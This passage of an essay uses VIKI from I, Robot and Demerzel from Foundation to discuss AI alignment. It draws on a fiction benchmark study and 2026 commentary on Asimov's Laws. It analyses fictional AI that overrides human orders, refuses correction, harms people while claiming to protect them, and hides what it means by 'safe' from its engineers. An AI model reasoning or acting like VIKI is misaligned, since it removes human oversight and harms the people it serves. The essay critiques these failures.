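The second row is most relevant to VIKI, because an order to do what is best for humanity is close to the rule she ends up with. A model does well with this order if its judgment is decent and badly if its judgment is corrupted, since the order leaves nearly everything to that judgment. Sermanet and colleagues also conclude that such a general rule relies too heavily on the model already being well behaved. The most resistant list was about 300,000 characters, too long for people to read and check easily.

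One question in the test accidentally resembles VIKI's case. The model that generated it misremembered why Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, launches its nuclear attack. In the film, Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. In the question, it acts logically and without malice to preserve life on the planet, which is more or less VIKI's motive. All three human judges rejected the launch, as did Gemini when given a set of rules. With those rules, Gemini also approved of asking human experts to check the computer's conclusions about humanity, which VIKI never does.

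In Sermanet and colleagues' survey of fiction, the most common reason for machines' bad decisions was that they misread their orders. The researchers conclude that such machines don't reflect modern AI, which is more than their test can support. The model was judging written answers, with no network of robots to control and nothing to gain, and the cases on which the judges were unanimous were probably the easy ones. The question about Skynet also starts after the computer has decided that its creators are the greatest danger. VIKI's mistake is reaching that conclusion, and the researchers admit that a question containing a flawed premise can't show whether the model would have arrived at that premise itself.

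The survey also includes bad decisions by Asimov's own helpful robots. The model that sorted the decisions listed the robots of "The Evitable Conflict" for taking away human autonomy, which it attributed to a lack of empathy. It also listed Giskard for altering a woman's emotions without considering other options.

### VIKI in the arguments of 2026

In September 2026 the investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote that nobody needs the government to make AI safe, because Asimov had answered the question in the 1940s. He said AI companies could "hardcode" the Laws of Robotics into their models today and asked what they were waiting for. Novak (2026) replied in Gizmodo the next day with *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI Apocalypse*.

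Novak doesn't mention VIKI or the film, but his best objection explains her behavior. If an AI takes "injure" to mean only physical injury, it can empty every bank account in America and claim it has hurt nobody. If it reads the word as broadly as possible, it may have to refuse any business deal that leaves a poorer person worse off. Hector relied on a narrow reading and VIKI on a broad one. Novak compares Winklevoss's plan to telling a chatbot to make no mistakes, and adds that the robot in "Runaround" can't follow the Laws properly either.

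Nautilus brought VIKI into the discussion eight days later, alongside a proposal from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell would give a machine the single aim of fulfilling human preferences but leave it uncertain what they are, so that it has to learn them by watching people. VIKI lacks this uncertainty. If she were unsure whether people wanted a curfew, an order to lift it would be good evidence that they didn't. Instead, she treats the order as one more sign that people can't look after themselves. Russell concedes that his approach has difficulties, and VIKI's example suggests that a machine might learn the wrong preferences by watching people fight wars.

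The fullest recent reading of VIKI is a June column in ZDNet Korea by Park Hyeong-bin (2026), who teaches ethics at Seoul National University of Education. The column is about why an AI might harm people and say that it is protecting them. Park thinks calling VIKI a rebel misses the point, because she doesn't hate humanity or seem to want power, and she applies the First Law more consistently than any human would. Park finds the curfew most frightening, when the NS-5s send people home as calmly as officials. This describes the quieter streets well, but it leaves out the attack on the police station and the strangling of Robertson.

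Park cites Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and VIKI uses individual people as a means to collective safety while calling it their protection. Park also takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that a word gets its meaning from how people use it together, so a machine can say "safe" and mean something else. Wittgenstein imagined everyone owning a box with something inside that they all call a beetle, though no one can look into anybody else's box. Park compares this with engineers who approve of a model's answers about safety but can't see what the model understands by the word. A difference in meaning might stay hidden until the system is powerful.

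Kant fits VIKI better than the beetle does. By the end of the film it is clear what VIKI means by safety, because she explains it, and Calvin and Spooner disagree with her. The beetle better fits the models that companies actually build.

### Where the comparison with today's AI fails

VIKI applies a rule far more broadly than its makers intended, and any capable system could do the same with a broad instruction in situations its writers didn't foresee. She also shows why it is dangerous to let a system decide which corrections to accept.

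VIKI is a poor guide to how such a problem would arise today. In the film, Lanning wrote three laws and built them into every machine's brain. Companies train most chatbots on huge amounts of text, as Nautilus explains, and then adjust them with feedback from people or other AIs. Some developers also use a loose list of principles to shape that training and keep a few hard rules for the most dangerous subjects. A model's behavior therefore comes from millions of small adjustments, and the model contains no written First Law that a critic could reinterpret. This makes Winklevoss's word "hardcode" misleading and supports the doubts Anissimov raised in 2004. Anyone who learns about AI from VIKI may expect that better wording would have prevented the disaster, or that a machine with the wrong aims will be able and willing to state them.

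She isn't entirely out of date, however. A trained model given written rules, as in Sermanet and colleagues' work, has to interpret them, and the wording affects the result. Nautilus also cites Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* (2009) finds serious flaws both in fixed rules and in learning alone and recommends combining them. Sonny roughly combines the two, since he has the Laws but also learned from Lanning.

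### Demerzel's absence

Nobody seems to have used Demerzel in a similar way. *Foundation* is only one of 824 titles in SciFi-Benchmark, and Nautilus discusses Asimov's late novels without mentioning the series. Even Murphy, a roboticist, judges Demerzel only by whether she is faithful to Asimov.

VIKI is easier to use as an example because she explains her whole argument in a few sentences at the end of one popular film, while viewers have to piece together Demerzel's rules over three seasons. But Demerzel would illustrate a worry that VIKI doesn't, that a capable machine will do what its owner wants and harm everyone else. Novak raises this worry when he objects that Winklevoss has forgotten the Pentagon. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, blacklisted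 the company. Murphy and David Woods argued in 2009 that the people who design and deploy machines are responsible for making them ethical. Demerzel, who weeps as she poisons Halima on an emperor's orders, would have been a better example for them than VIKI.
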